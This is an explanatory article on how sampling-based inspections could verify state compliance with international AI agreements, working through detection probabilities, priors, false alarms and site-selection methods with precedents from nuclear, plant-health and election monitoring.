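# Sampling-based inspection for verifying compliance with international AI agreements

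## What would an AI agreement ask inspectors to check?

Sampling-based inspection means examining some of the places, machines or records an agreement covers and inferring whether the rest comply. Nuclear and chemical inspectors partly work this way, as do election observers, who visit a selection of polling stations. Under an international AI agreement, inspectors would enter a fraction of a country's data centres, examine a fraction of the chips and computing records there, and report on whether the country as a whole keeps its commitments. Verification is the gathering and judging of such evidence. The inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is being checked, and the verifier is the state or international body checking it.

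Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states are more likely to sign rules they can check. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give reliable warnings before a violator has gained a meaningful advantage. A state can collect some evidence without anyone's permission, using tools such as satellites and intercepted signals, which diplomats call national technical means. Inspections require the host's consent, and Wasil and colleagues expect some governments to find them intrusive and to worry about privacy and sovereignty. Sampling lightens the burden because inspectors enter fewer buildings and see fewer secrets, but they must infer the state of everything they did not visit.

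No known AI agreement provides for inspections, so claims about how well they would work rest on experience in other fields, probability calculations and technical proposals untested at treaty scale. New proposals still start from precedent. For example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how far the United States and China could verify each other's commitments.

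As far as the public record shows, the US and China had not discussed inspection by December 2026. Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in late September that they had just held a first dialogue on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he named the testing of models before release as one topic, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump came home on 20 November announcing "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)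 found no details of what they would contain. Press reports do not make clear whether the November round took place as a separate session. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

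### Training runs, chips and data centres

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Computers pass huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question.

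Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for drawing images. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that holds these chips in racks, with the electricity supply, cooling and network cables they need. The cables are important in training because thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results.

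The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A calculation with round, illustrative numbers shows where a total of that size comes from. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

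10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 60 days. Two buildings with 5,000 chips each could reach it in 30, if the connection between them were good enough. An inspector who counts the chips in one building therefore learns how much computing the building could do in a month, but not how much it did or whether that work was part of a larger computation.

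### The rules inspectors would check

Wasil and colleagues sort the likely violations into unauthorised AI development and unauthorised data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, have an agreement between the United States and China in mind and start from policy goals, such as knowing where AI chips are and that nobody is using them for a large training run. Together, the two works describe four kinds of rule that inspectors might have to check.

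A cap on training size would forbid any run above a stated number of FLOP. A milder version would let developers exceed the cap with a licence, while a stricter one would allow only a joint international project to exceed it. An agreement might also restrict the data or algorithms developers use. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a run as a stand-in for danger. They think an ideal agreement might instead base approval on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to build or use. But they consider AI safety too poorly understood at present to discuss how to verify that.

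To check compliance with a cap, inspectors must reconstruct past computation, and walking through a data centre reveals little about what its chips did last month. Wasil and colleagues think that data centre inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Inspectors could roughly estimate the operations performed from the building's energy consumption, though this might reveal only large violations. They could also visit the developer to interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code.

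A ban on unreported data centres would require each state to declare its computing facilities, and it might come with limits on their number, location, capacity or networking. At a declared site, inspectors would check whether the number of chips and the way they are connected match the declaration. Negotiators would have to set a minimum size below which facilities are exempt. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting sites with few AI chips, but they warn that advances in distributed training, in which separate facilities work on one model, could allow groups of around 5,000 chips to carry out a large training run together. Even relatively small data centres might then need monitoring, which would give inspectors more sites to cover.

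An agreement could also require chips to have certain features. A chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The method depends on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Other designs would have chips send an alert when someone uses them without authorisation, or would pair each chip with a secure processor that saves snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it may connect to. Inspectors would check that the chips in the racks have the required feature and that nobody has tampered with it. They might also visit the factories to count the chips produced and check that their design complies with the agreement. Much of this hardware is not ready, and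 Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of research and development, although they think physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology.

An agreement could also restrict certain chips to permitted uses, for example allowing inference but not training. Scher and Thiergart think an especially promising way to enforce this is for operators to wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text a model produces for its users, but not gradients, the far larger corrections to the weights that chips must exchange when they train a model together. A verifier could check this setup by examining and monitoring the equipment, without access to the operator's code.

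### From a list of sites to a sample

Suppose a state declares 200 data centres under an agreement, and inspectors may visit 20 of them a year. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The 200 facilities in the example are declared sites. Any data centre that the state has not reported is an undeclared site, whether the state is hiding it, overlooked it or interprets the definition of a data centre differently. In statistics, the population is everything that a conclusion is about. If the question is whether the state is training forbidden models anywhere, the population is every data centre where it could do so, declared or not. Inspectors draw their sample from a list called the sampling frame, which here contains the 200 declared sites. The frame and the population are the same only if the declaration is complete.

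In a random sample, every unit on the list has a known chance, above zero, of being selected. Inspectors could number the sites from 1 to 200 and draw 20 numbers by lot, giving each site a one in ten chance. Knowing that chance lets them draw statistical conclusions about the 180 sites they do not enter. If the host government picked the 20 sites, even thorough visits would be evidence about those 20 only, since the host could have steered inspectors away from sites it wanted to hide. Inspectors who follow their own suspicions may well find more violations than they would by drawing lots, but they also can't use the same simple calculation to generalize from visited sites to unvisited ones.

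How much inspectors can learn from a sample of declared sites depends on the rule. A state can exceed a training cap, remove a chip feature or misuse an inference-only facility at a declared site, and a random sample has some chance of including that site. If the rule bans unreported data centres, the violating sites are not on the declared list, so inspectors can't find them by sampling from it and need other evidence.

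Most violations of a cap would also be over before inspectors arrived. At 20 visits a year, inspectors working through the list in rotation would need ten years to see every site once, while the illustrative training run above took 30 days. A late visit would be useful only if the run had left traces that inspectors could still find.

### Sites, chips and records

After arriving at the 20 chosen sites, inspectors would probably have to sample again to decide what to examine, because a large data centre holds far more than a team can check by hand in a few days.

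Inspectors could sample chips by picking entries at random from the operator's inventory, perhaps a table of serial numbers and rack positions, and checking in person whether the right chip is in the right place with the right features. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version that needs no special hardware, in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, whereas a hidden building may be hard to find and distributed training makes any single building less important.

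Inspectors could also sample records of computing work. An operator would keep a register of which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Inspectors would select some of the entries and rerun part of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the result matches the register. The register would count work in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The illustrative run above used 7.2 million chip-hours. If the sampled entries match, the operator can argue that too few hours are left unexplained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to set up a data centre that rival states would both trust, so this kind of check remains a proposal.

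Evidence about one of these units is weak evidence about the others. Every chip in a building may be present and unaltered while the register leaves out a month of work. An accurate register at one site is no evidence about chips that the operator never put in the inventory, or about other sites. A clean sample is one in which inspectors find no violation. Clean samples of 20 sites, 500 chips and 50 register entries support quite different conclusions about the state that declared them.

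## What does a clean sample prove?

Twenty clean visits prove only that inspectors found no violation at 20 sites. Whether they are good evidence about the other 180 depends on how likely inspectors would be to find nothing if the state were cheating. That probability can be calculated exactly if inspectors choose the sites at random and the number of sites in violation is assumed. The figures below are calculated for the invented 200-site state.

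### The chance of missing every violation

Suppose the list has N sites, D of which are violating the agreement, and inspectors visit n sites from the list. Assume for now that a visit to a violating site always reveals the violation. Inspectors draw without replacement, so they do not visit the same site twice in one round.

Write C(a, b) for the number of different groups of b things that one can pick from a things. From three sites, for example, one can pick three different pairs, so C(3, 2) = 3. Inspectors could end up with any of C(N, n) groups of sites, and drawing by lot makes each group equally likely. A group contains no violating site only if all its members come from the N − D compliant ones, and there are C(N − D, n) such groups. The chance of missing every violation is the share of all possible groups that contain none:

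chance of a miss = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

The detection probability, the chance that the plan finds at least one violation, is one minus this.

With a single violating site and 20 visits, the formula reduces to 180/200. The site escapes nine times in ten, and inspectors find it with a probability of 10%. With ten violating sites, it is easier to follow the sites one at a time. The first escapes if it is among the 180 unvisited sites, a chance of 180/200. If it does, 179 of the other 199 sites are unvisited, so the second escapes with a chance of 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth:

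180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

Inspectors therefore have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

Plant-health inspectors use the same formula to decide how many boxes of fruit or cut flowers to open. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) publishes tables for these inspectors, and the entries for a consignment of 200 units apply unchanged to 200 data centres. The last two columns below come from EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006).

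| Violating sites among 200 | Chance that 20 visits find at least one | Visits needed for a 90% chance | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 180 | 190 |
| 2 | 19% | 137 | 155 |
| 4 | 35% | 87 | 105 |
| 10 | 66% | 41 | 51 |

Detection becomes certain only when inspectors visit more sites than there are compliant ones. If ten of the 200 sites are violating, that takes 191 visits, and if only one is, it takes all 200.

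The formula holds wherever the violating sites are, as long as inspectors draw sites individually. EPPO warns that detection becomes less likely when infested units are clustered and inspectors examine whole batches. Suppose the 200 sites lie in ten regions of 20, and inspectors save on travel by choosing one region at random and visiting every site in it. If all ten violating sites are in the same region, the chance of finding any falls from 66% to 10%, even though inspectors still make 20 visits.

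### Planning the number of visits

Inspectors planning a campaign have to work backwards. They choose the chance of a miss they can accept, usually written β, and look for the number of visits that achieves it. The exact formula is awkward to solve for n, but a small simplification helps. Suppose that every violating site had the same chance of escaping, 1 − n/N, whatever happened to the others. All D of them would then escape with a probability of (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself D times. Setting this equal to β, taking the D-th root of both sides and rearranging gives

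n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, has long planned with this formula, and IAEA (1982) sets out its derivation in a statistical manual. For ten violating sites and a 10% chance of a miss, the tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so n is 200 × 0.206, or 41.1. The manual tells inspectors to round up, which makes 42 visits, one more than the exact answer. The simplification errs on the side of too many visits because it ignores how the chance of escape shrinks from 180/200 to 171/191 as the violating sites use up the unvisited places. A more precise version in the same manual gives 41:

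n ≈ ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1)

The difference rarely matters in practice. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr compared the IAEA's formula with an exact probability calculation. For all cases relevant to nuclear inspections, the exact method required the same number of samples or at most three fewer.

Far more depends on D, which inspectors do not know, so they plan around the smallest number of violations that would matter. In the IAEA manual, this number is the amount of nuclear material whose loss inspectors must notice, divided by the average amount in one container. One worked example has 12,000 containers holding 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. That much uranium would fill 75 containers, so D is 75 and the formula gives 470 samples, less than 4%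 of the stock.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could find D the same way. If a state had to spread the illustrative 10,000-chip training run over ten sites with 1,000 spare chips each, D would be ten, and 41 visits would give a 90% chance of detection. If one site had 10,000 spare chips, D would be one, and the same chance would take 180 visits. The choice of D also depends on time, because one site with 1,000 spare chips could complete the run in 300 days instead of 30. Negotiators would have to judge which of these evasions is dangerous enough to plan for, because the formula does not determine that.

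If a treaty required inspecting a fixed percentage of sites, such as a tenth a year, the chance of detecting violations would depend on the total number of sites. EPPO advises against fixed percentages as a general method and gives the example of trucks on which one box in ten is infested. Opening 2% of the boxes has a 19% chance of finding the infestation on a truck with 100 boxes and an 88% chance on one with 1,000. To reach 95%, inspectors need to open 25 boxes on the first truck and 28 on the second, so the number they need to open hardly depends on the total when they are looking for a given share of bad units.

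The total number of units matters a great deal when inspectors are looking for a fixed number of bad ones. In EPPO's tables, a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten bad units takes 41 inspections if there are 200 units in total, but 411 if there are 2,000. A cap on training is closer to this fixed-number case, because a forbidden run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many other data centres the country has. A state with more sites would therefore need proportionally more visits for the same assurance.

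### What a clean result rules out

After a round of visits, the same formula shows how many violating sites would be hard to reconcile with the result. If 26 of the 200 sites were in violation, 20 random visits would still turn up nothing 5.3% of the time. With 27 violating sites, this would happen 4.7% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 20 therefore rules out 27 or more violating sites, but there could still be as many as 26, or 13% of the list. To rule out ten or more, inspectors would need 51 clean visits, and to rule out even one they would need 190. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling* derives bounds on how large a clean sample must be to guarantee, with a given confidence, that a lot contains no more than a stated number of defective items.

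The 95% confidence level means that if a state had 27 or more violating sites, inspectors using this method would get a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the state has at most 26 violating sites. Nor is 26 an estimate of how many violating sites exist, since a fully compliant state would produce the same clean sample.

Other fields accept this limit on sampling. EPPO tells plant inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only show with a known level of confidence that infestation is below a specified level. In animal and human health, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every individual with a perfect test, and no such test exists.

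Health researchers can also recognise when a sample is too small to support any conclusion. In *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, researchers chose a level of infection they wanted to exclude, then compared the hypothesis that the true level was at or above this threshold with the hypothesis that it was below. If the test results left both with a high probability, they treated the evidence as insufficient. Twenty clean visits are similarly inconclusive if the threshold is ten violating sites. A compliant state would produce a clean sample every time, and a state with ten violating sites would produce one about one time in three, so the result favours compliance but is far from ruling out ten violating sites.

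### Inspections that miss violations

So far we have assumed that inspectors recognise every violation they encounter. Let q be the chance that inspecting a violating site reveals the violation, and suppose q is 70%. If only one site is in violation, 20 visits have a 10% chance of including it, and inspectors then have a 70% chance of recognising the violation. The probability of detection therefore falls from 10% to 7%.

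With several violating sites, the exact calculation has to account for each possible number of violating sites in the sample. If the sample includes two, for example, inspectors miss both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3. Weighting each case by its probability gives a detection probability of about 52% for ten violating sites, down from 66%. A simpler estimate gives nearly the same result. Each violating site goes undetected with a probability of 1 − q × n/N, or 0.93, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.93¹⁰, or 48%.

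Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, uses both versions to plan a search for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 working Starlink internet satellites. No such inspections exist, but the statistical problem is almost the same as for the data centres. Huber points out that for small samples only the product of q and the sampled fraction matters. Twenty visits with a q of 0.7 are therefore about as effective as 14 perfect ones. In the 200-site example, inspectors would need 29 visits to get back to 66%.

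Visiting more sites can only partly make up for inspections that miss violations. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, add measurement error to the IAEA's sampling formula. They find that a larger sample can reach the desired detection probability only if using the instrument on every defective item would exceed that probability. If one of 200 data centres were in violation, inspectors with a q of 0.7 who visited all 200 once would have a 70% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, they would need a better inspection method or a second inspection of each site. Lu and colleagues propose using more accurate instruments on smaller parts of the sample to catch what the first instrument misses.

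The value of 0.7 for q is an assumption. Nuclear inspectors can measure an instrument's error in a laboratory, but q for data centres would have to come from exercises in which one team hides a violation and another looks for it. A verifier would also need a separate q for each rule, because a missing chip is easier to recognise than a training run that ended months ago.

### Repeated rounds

A state that keeps violating the agreement has to avoid detection every year. If inspectors draw a fresh random sample of 20 sites annually, the chance that they miss a single violating site five years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that they find it within five years is about 41%. If ten sites are in violation throughout, the chance of missing all of them every year is 0.34⁵, or less than 0.5%, so the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. With a q of 0.7, the five-year chance of detection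 falls to 30% for one violating site and about 97% for ten.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the violation, or some trace of it, remains each year. It suits a missing chip feature or a badly configured inference-only site better than a 30-day training run whose records the operator has deleted. It also assumes that each visit is an independent chance to notice the problem. If a method of concealment fooled inspectors at a site in the first year, it could well fool them again in the third. The 30% and 97% would then be too optimistic, but the figures for perfect inspection would not change.

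Inspectors could instead skip sites they had already visited. Over five years they would visit 100 different sites and have a 50% chance of finding a single persistent violator, rather than 41%. But the operator of a visited site would know that inspectors wouldn't return until the cycle ended, and could begin a violation in the meantime. A fresh draw each year covers fewer different sites, but any site could be inspected in any year.

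### From detection to the probability of compliance

If inspectors find nothing, governments will want to know how likely it is that the state is complying. The detection probability alone is not enough to work this out, because it assumes the state is cheating. Governments also need to estimate how likely cheating seemed before the inspection, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule shows how much the inspection should change that estimate.

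Imagine 1,000 states with 200 sites each. In 200 of them, ten sites are in violation, and the other 800 states comply fully, so the prior probability of cheating is 20%. Inspectors visit 20 sites in each state and recognise every violation they encounter. All 800 compliant states produce clean samples, and so do about 68 of the 200 cheating ones, because a sample of 20 misses ten violating sites 34% of the time. Of the 868 states with clean samples, 68 are cheating, or about 8%. In general, with p for the prior probability of cheating and m for the chance of a miss:

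probability of cheating after a clean sample = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If each of the 200 cheating states had only one violating site, 180 of them would produce clean samples. The probability that a state with a clean sample is cheating would then be 180 out of 980, or about 18%, only slightly below the initial 20%. A clean result from the same 20 visits is therefore useful evidence against a widespread violation but almost no evidence against an isolated one.

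In practice, a verifier would not know whether to suspect a small violation or a large one. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to one violating site, 10% to ten, and 80% to full compliance. After a clean sample, the total probability of cheating falls from 20% to about 13%, but the single-site case's share of that probability rises from half to nearly three-quarters, because sampling is more likely to miss one violating site than ten.

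A government's prior belief about cheating can affect its conclusion more than the inspection does. Suppose two governments read the same report on 20 clean visits, and both worry about a ten-site violation. Beforehand, one put the probability of cheating at 5% and the other at 50%. Afterwards, they should put it at about 2% and 25%. The second government may still refuse to call the state compliant, even though it has updated correctly on the report.

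An apparently neutral prior does not avoid the problem. Huber treats every possible number of warheads in the satellite network as equally likely before inspection. If inspectors then examine a random tenth of the satellites, recognise a warhead 90% of the time and find none, the probability that there are at most five warheads is only 43%. By the same formula, the probability that there are none is about 9%. These probabilities are low because the prior makes thousands of warheads as plausible as zero. Applied to the 200 data centres with perfect inspection, the same kind of prior would put the probability of full compliance after 20 clean visits at about 10%. The earlier prior, with a 20% chance of ten violating sites, puts it at 92%. Only the prior differs between these two results, so a verifier who quotes a probability of compliance must also state and defend the prior behind it.

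Huber thinks the low figure need not make the inspections worthless. A state that had placed five warheads in orbit would face about a 37% risk of discovery, which he believes may be enough to deter it. Deterrence does not depend on an outside observer's prior, since the violator knows how many warheads it has and can calculate its own risk. But the risk of discovery alone does not determine whether a state is deterred. A government that expected a decisive advantage might accept 37%, while one that feared sanctions might not accept 10%. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA expects better detection to deter more strongly but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It also promises credible assurance that states keep their commitments, but says absolute assurance is impossible.

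### False alarms

The calculations have also assumed that inspectors never accuse a compliant site. In practice, a chip might be missing from its rack because it is being repaired, or a computing log might not match the register because of a software fault. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation at 5% of the compliant sites they visited, a fully compliant state would have a 64% chance of at least one false accusation in 20 visits. That is almost the same as the 66% chance of catching a state with ten violating sites when inspectors make no errors.

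An alarm would then be weak evidence of a violation. If the prior probability of ten violating sites is 20%, at least one alarm in 20 visits raises it only to about 25%. If there were no false alarms, a single alarm would prove a violation. A verifier therefore needs to know both the false-alarm rate and q before it decides how to respond to an alarm.

Health researchers handle the problem by tolerating some positive results. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes Cameron and Baldock's method for finite populations and tests that can give both false positives and false negatives. If the number of positive tests does not exceed a cut-off, an analyst can claim, for example, 95% confidence that infection is below a stated level.

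The cut-off is sensitive to the assumed rate of false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates it for two tapeworm tests, one for people and one for pigs, which are equally good at detecting real cases. With 500 subjects and a target of less than 1% infected, a region can pass with up to 14 positives on the human test but only seven on the pig test, which raises fewer false alarms. Investigators who overestimate the rate set the cut-off too high and may dismiss real infections as errors, while those who underestimate it may refuse to declare a healthy region free of disease.

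Huber's proposed detector wrongly flags one harmless satellite in a thousand, so a search of the whole network would produce at most about ten false alarms. An arms control verifier would find it hard to dismiss several apparent violations just because statistics predicted them. Under Huber's plan, another spacecraft would instead examine the flagged satellites more closely for gamma rays from a nuclear chain reaction.

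Data centre inspectors could do something similar. If an independent second check also had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a compliant state would face at least one confirmed accusation over 20 visits would fall from 64% to about 5%. But if each check detected only 70% of real violations, requiring both to agree would lower q from 0.7 to 0.49.

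## How is a representative sample of sites obtained?

The detection probabilities above hold only if inspectors draw from a complete list of sites, give every site a known chance of selection, and enter every site they draw. A state that wants to hide a violation can interfere with each of these steps.

### Building and testing the list

Negotiators have to define the population of sites before anyone can list them. Election observers face the same task, and *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* describes their method. It was published by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that works with civic groups on election monitoring. In a quick count, observers collect the official tallies from a random sample of polling stations to check the national result. Electoral law defines the population of eligible voters. An AI agreement would need its own rule for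 which facilities count, including how large they must be and whether half-built sites qualify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips and share an owner or operator.

The state's declaration gives inspectors a first list of sites, but they can't rely on it alone. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that a violator may tamper with the population before inspectors sample from it. Inspectors therefore need a second list that they compile without the state's help.

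Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how researchers can find AI data centres using public information. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then studies building permits and satellite images. It looks for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found the buildings in satellite images of the county and confirmed the match by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

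Inspectors could compare a state's declared list of sites with the results of an independent search. Suppose a state declares 200 data centres, and the search finds 50, of which 45 are on the state's list. If undeclared sites were as easy to find as declared ones, the declaration would cover about 90% of all sites, and the true total would be about 222. Hidden sites are probably harder to find, so the real total could be higher. The state would also have to explain the five sites it left out.

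Another way to test whether a list of sites is complete is to compare the computing power at those sites with that of all the chips manufacturers have sold, as Epoch AI does. By this measure, its list covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A verifier with access to manufacturers' and customs records might be able to make a more precise comparison for a single state.

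Small sites are the easiest to miss. Epoch AI says that data centres drawing less than 100 megawatts (MW) often escape its search and could together hold a lot of computing power. Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW and has computing power equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the same ratio, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw only about 8 MW. Some larger sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

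A list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's list had 86 sites in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, and has 99 in its latest version. The power capacity of the largest known site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Inspectors would need to update their list before each round and then freeze it on an agreed date, so that nobody could add or remove sites once the draw began.

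### Choosing the unit

Election quick counts sample polling stations because individual votes are secret and the station is the smallest unit with an official tally. For data centres, inspectors could sample whole campuses or single buildings. Epoch AI treats a campus as one data centre and, as a rule of thumb, groups buildings less than 10 km apart.

Whether inspectors sample whole campuses or individual buildings affects how likely they are to visit a given campus. Suppose ten of the 200 declared sites are campuses of ten buildings each and the other 190 are single buildings. If inspectors draw 20 sites, each campus has a 10% chance of a visit. If they draw 20 of the 290 buildings, they have about a 52% chance of entering at least one building on a given campus. But a team that enters one building may learn little about the other nine, and a training run could use all ten. If the rule limits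 the size of training runs, drawing whole campuses and sending larger teams makes more sense.

### Drawing the sites

For Peru's 2001 presidential election, observers needed a sample of 1,020 of the 90,780 polling stations, or one in 89. They drew a number from 1 to 89 out of a hat, got 54, and took the 54th station on the list, the 143rd, and every 89th after that. The National Democratic Institute (NDI) recommends shuffling the list beforehand, because a list sorted by region or size could bias the result.

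Systematic sampling would pick every tenth data centre on a list of 200. Suppose the list gives ten sites for each operator, with the largest first. A draw that starts at the first site would then include every operator's largest site, and any other start would include none of them. Shuffling the list first prevents this, but if the visits are spread over a year, a state that knew the shuffled order could work out from the first visit which 19 sites would come next. When a state might cheat, inspectors should therefore draw each site separately and announce it only when they are ready to go.

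### Access and refusals

Inspectors will sometimes be unable to enter sites in their sample. NDI says that no large quick count has ever obtained data from every polling station in its sample, and that groups doing one for the first time typically get about 75% of the data within three hours. The missing stations are rarely typical, since remote areas report less often. NDI's remedy is to draw extra stations at the start and place at least half of them in rural areas.

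Drawing extra sites works well when bad weather or a broken telephone line keeps inspectors from visiting a site, but not when a state chooses which inspections to block. Suppose that inspectors replace every refused site and that refusing has no consequences for the state. The state can then refuse whenever a violating site is drawn, so inspectors will complete 20 visits with zero probability of detecting a violation, however many there are.

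A state with ten violating sites has a 66% chance that at least one of them is in a draw of 20. If a refusal counts as a separate result, the state must then either admit inspectors or have its refusal recorded. Inspectors who complete 18 clean visits and meet two refusals should report both numbers. If they also visit two easier sites, they should report those visits separately.

A compliant state might also refuse a visit, perhaps because of a fire or a military project in the same building. Inspectors could offer to return within days or accept other evidence, and track how often the state refuses. If a compliant state had innocent reasons to refuse one visit in 50, it would refuse three or more of 20 visits less than 1% of the time. Three refusals would then justify an investigation, even without evidence against any particular site.

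### Large and small sites

A simple random sample gives every site the same chance of selection whatever its size, but AI computing power is spread very unevenly across sites. Of the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list, the five with the highest power capacity have about 28% of the total. Since the list leaves out many small sites, the largest 5% of all data centres probably have a bigger share. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

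Suppose ten of the 200 sites in the running example hold half of the state's computing power. A simple random sample of 20 sites includes one of these large sites on average, but it misses all ten about 34% of the time. When that happens, the 20 visits cover about 5% of the state's computing power.

A stratified sample avoids this. Inspectors divide the list into large and small sites, decide how many of each to visit, and choose sites at random within each group. They could visit all ten large sites and ten of the 190 small ones, which would always cover about 53% of the computing power. But each small site would then have only about a 5% chance of a visit, half its chance in a simple random sample. A state that knew this could spread a forbidden training run over ten small sites. The last column of the table shows the chance that inspectors would find at least one of these sites, assuming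 every visit to a violating site reveals the violation.

| Plan for 20 visits | Chance of visiting a given large site | Chance of visiting a given small site | Chance of finding at least one of ten violating small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Five large sites, 15 small | 50% | 8% | 57% |
| All ten large sites, ten small | 100% | 5% | 43% |

In size-weighted sampling, each site's chance of selection is proportional to its computing power. Each large site in the example has 5% of the total, so with ten visits it would have a 50% chance of selection, while a small site would have less than 3%. With 20 visits, each large site's chance reaches 100%, which gives the plan in the last row of the table. The Chemical Weapons Convention weights selection differently, with a country's chance depending partly on how many facilities it has declared (Sengupta and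 Hassan, 2018, *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

Size-weighting needs reliable size figures, and an operator could make a visit less likely by declaring fewer chips. Inspectors could instead estimate size from outside, for example from a building's cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With ten visits, such an error would change a large site's chance of selection from 50% to about 36% if its size were underestimated, or 69% if it were overestimated. That is tolerable if inspectors record the chances they actually used, but the estimates will be worst for sites that are hard to see.

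Inspectors can also draw clusters of sites, such as one of the ten regions in the earlier example. If they visit every site in the region they draw, they have a 10% chance of finding a violation when all ten violating sites are in one region, and they are certain to find one when each region has one. As a compromise, they can draw five regions and then four sites in each, which still takes 20 visits. Their chance of finding a violation is then 48% if all the violating sites are in one region and 67% if each region has one. Travel costs more than for a single region, but a state gains much less by grouping its violations.

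### Estimating an average and finding a violation

Peru's quick count was designed to estimate the national vote to within about a third of a percentage point, although NDI notes that the true margin is somewhat wider because observers sample whole polling stations. The sample contained only 1.1% of the stations, so if officials had forged the tally at one station, the sample would have had a 1.1% chance of including it. If they had forged the tallies at 50 stations, the chance of including at least one would have been about 43%.

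The sample was still good enough for its purpose, because a few forged stations would hardly change a national total. A sample of data centres would also be good enough if inspectors wanted to estimate the average share of computing power used for inference. But a forbidden training run at a single data centre could be the violation that the agreement exists to prevent, even though it would barely affect any average.

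Inspectors looking for a rare violation should use whatever information they have about where it might be. Suppose one of the 200 sites is in violation and intelligence points to ten suspects, with a 50% chance that the violating site is among them. Inspectors visit all ten and draw another ten at random from the rest:

0.5 + 0.5 × 10/190 ≈ 0.53

Suppose one of 200 sites is violating the agreement and inspectors can visit 20. If they choose all 20 at random, they find the violation 10% of the time. If they instead visit ten sites flagged by intelligence, with a 50% chance that the violating site is among them, and choose the other ten at random from the remaining sites, they find it 53% of the time. Ten sites chosen at random would include the violating one 5% of the time, so targeting improves detection whenever the flagged sites have more than a 5% chance of including it. A report from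 the Asan Institute for Policy Studies calculates how many inspections North Korea's weapons sites would require and adds that inspectors also need good detective skills.

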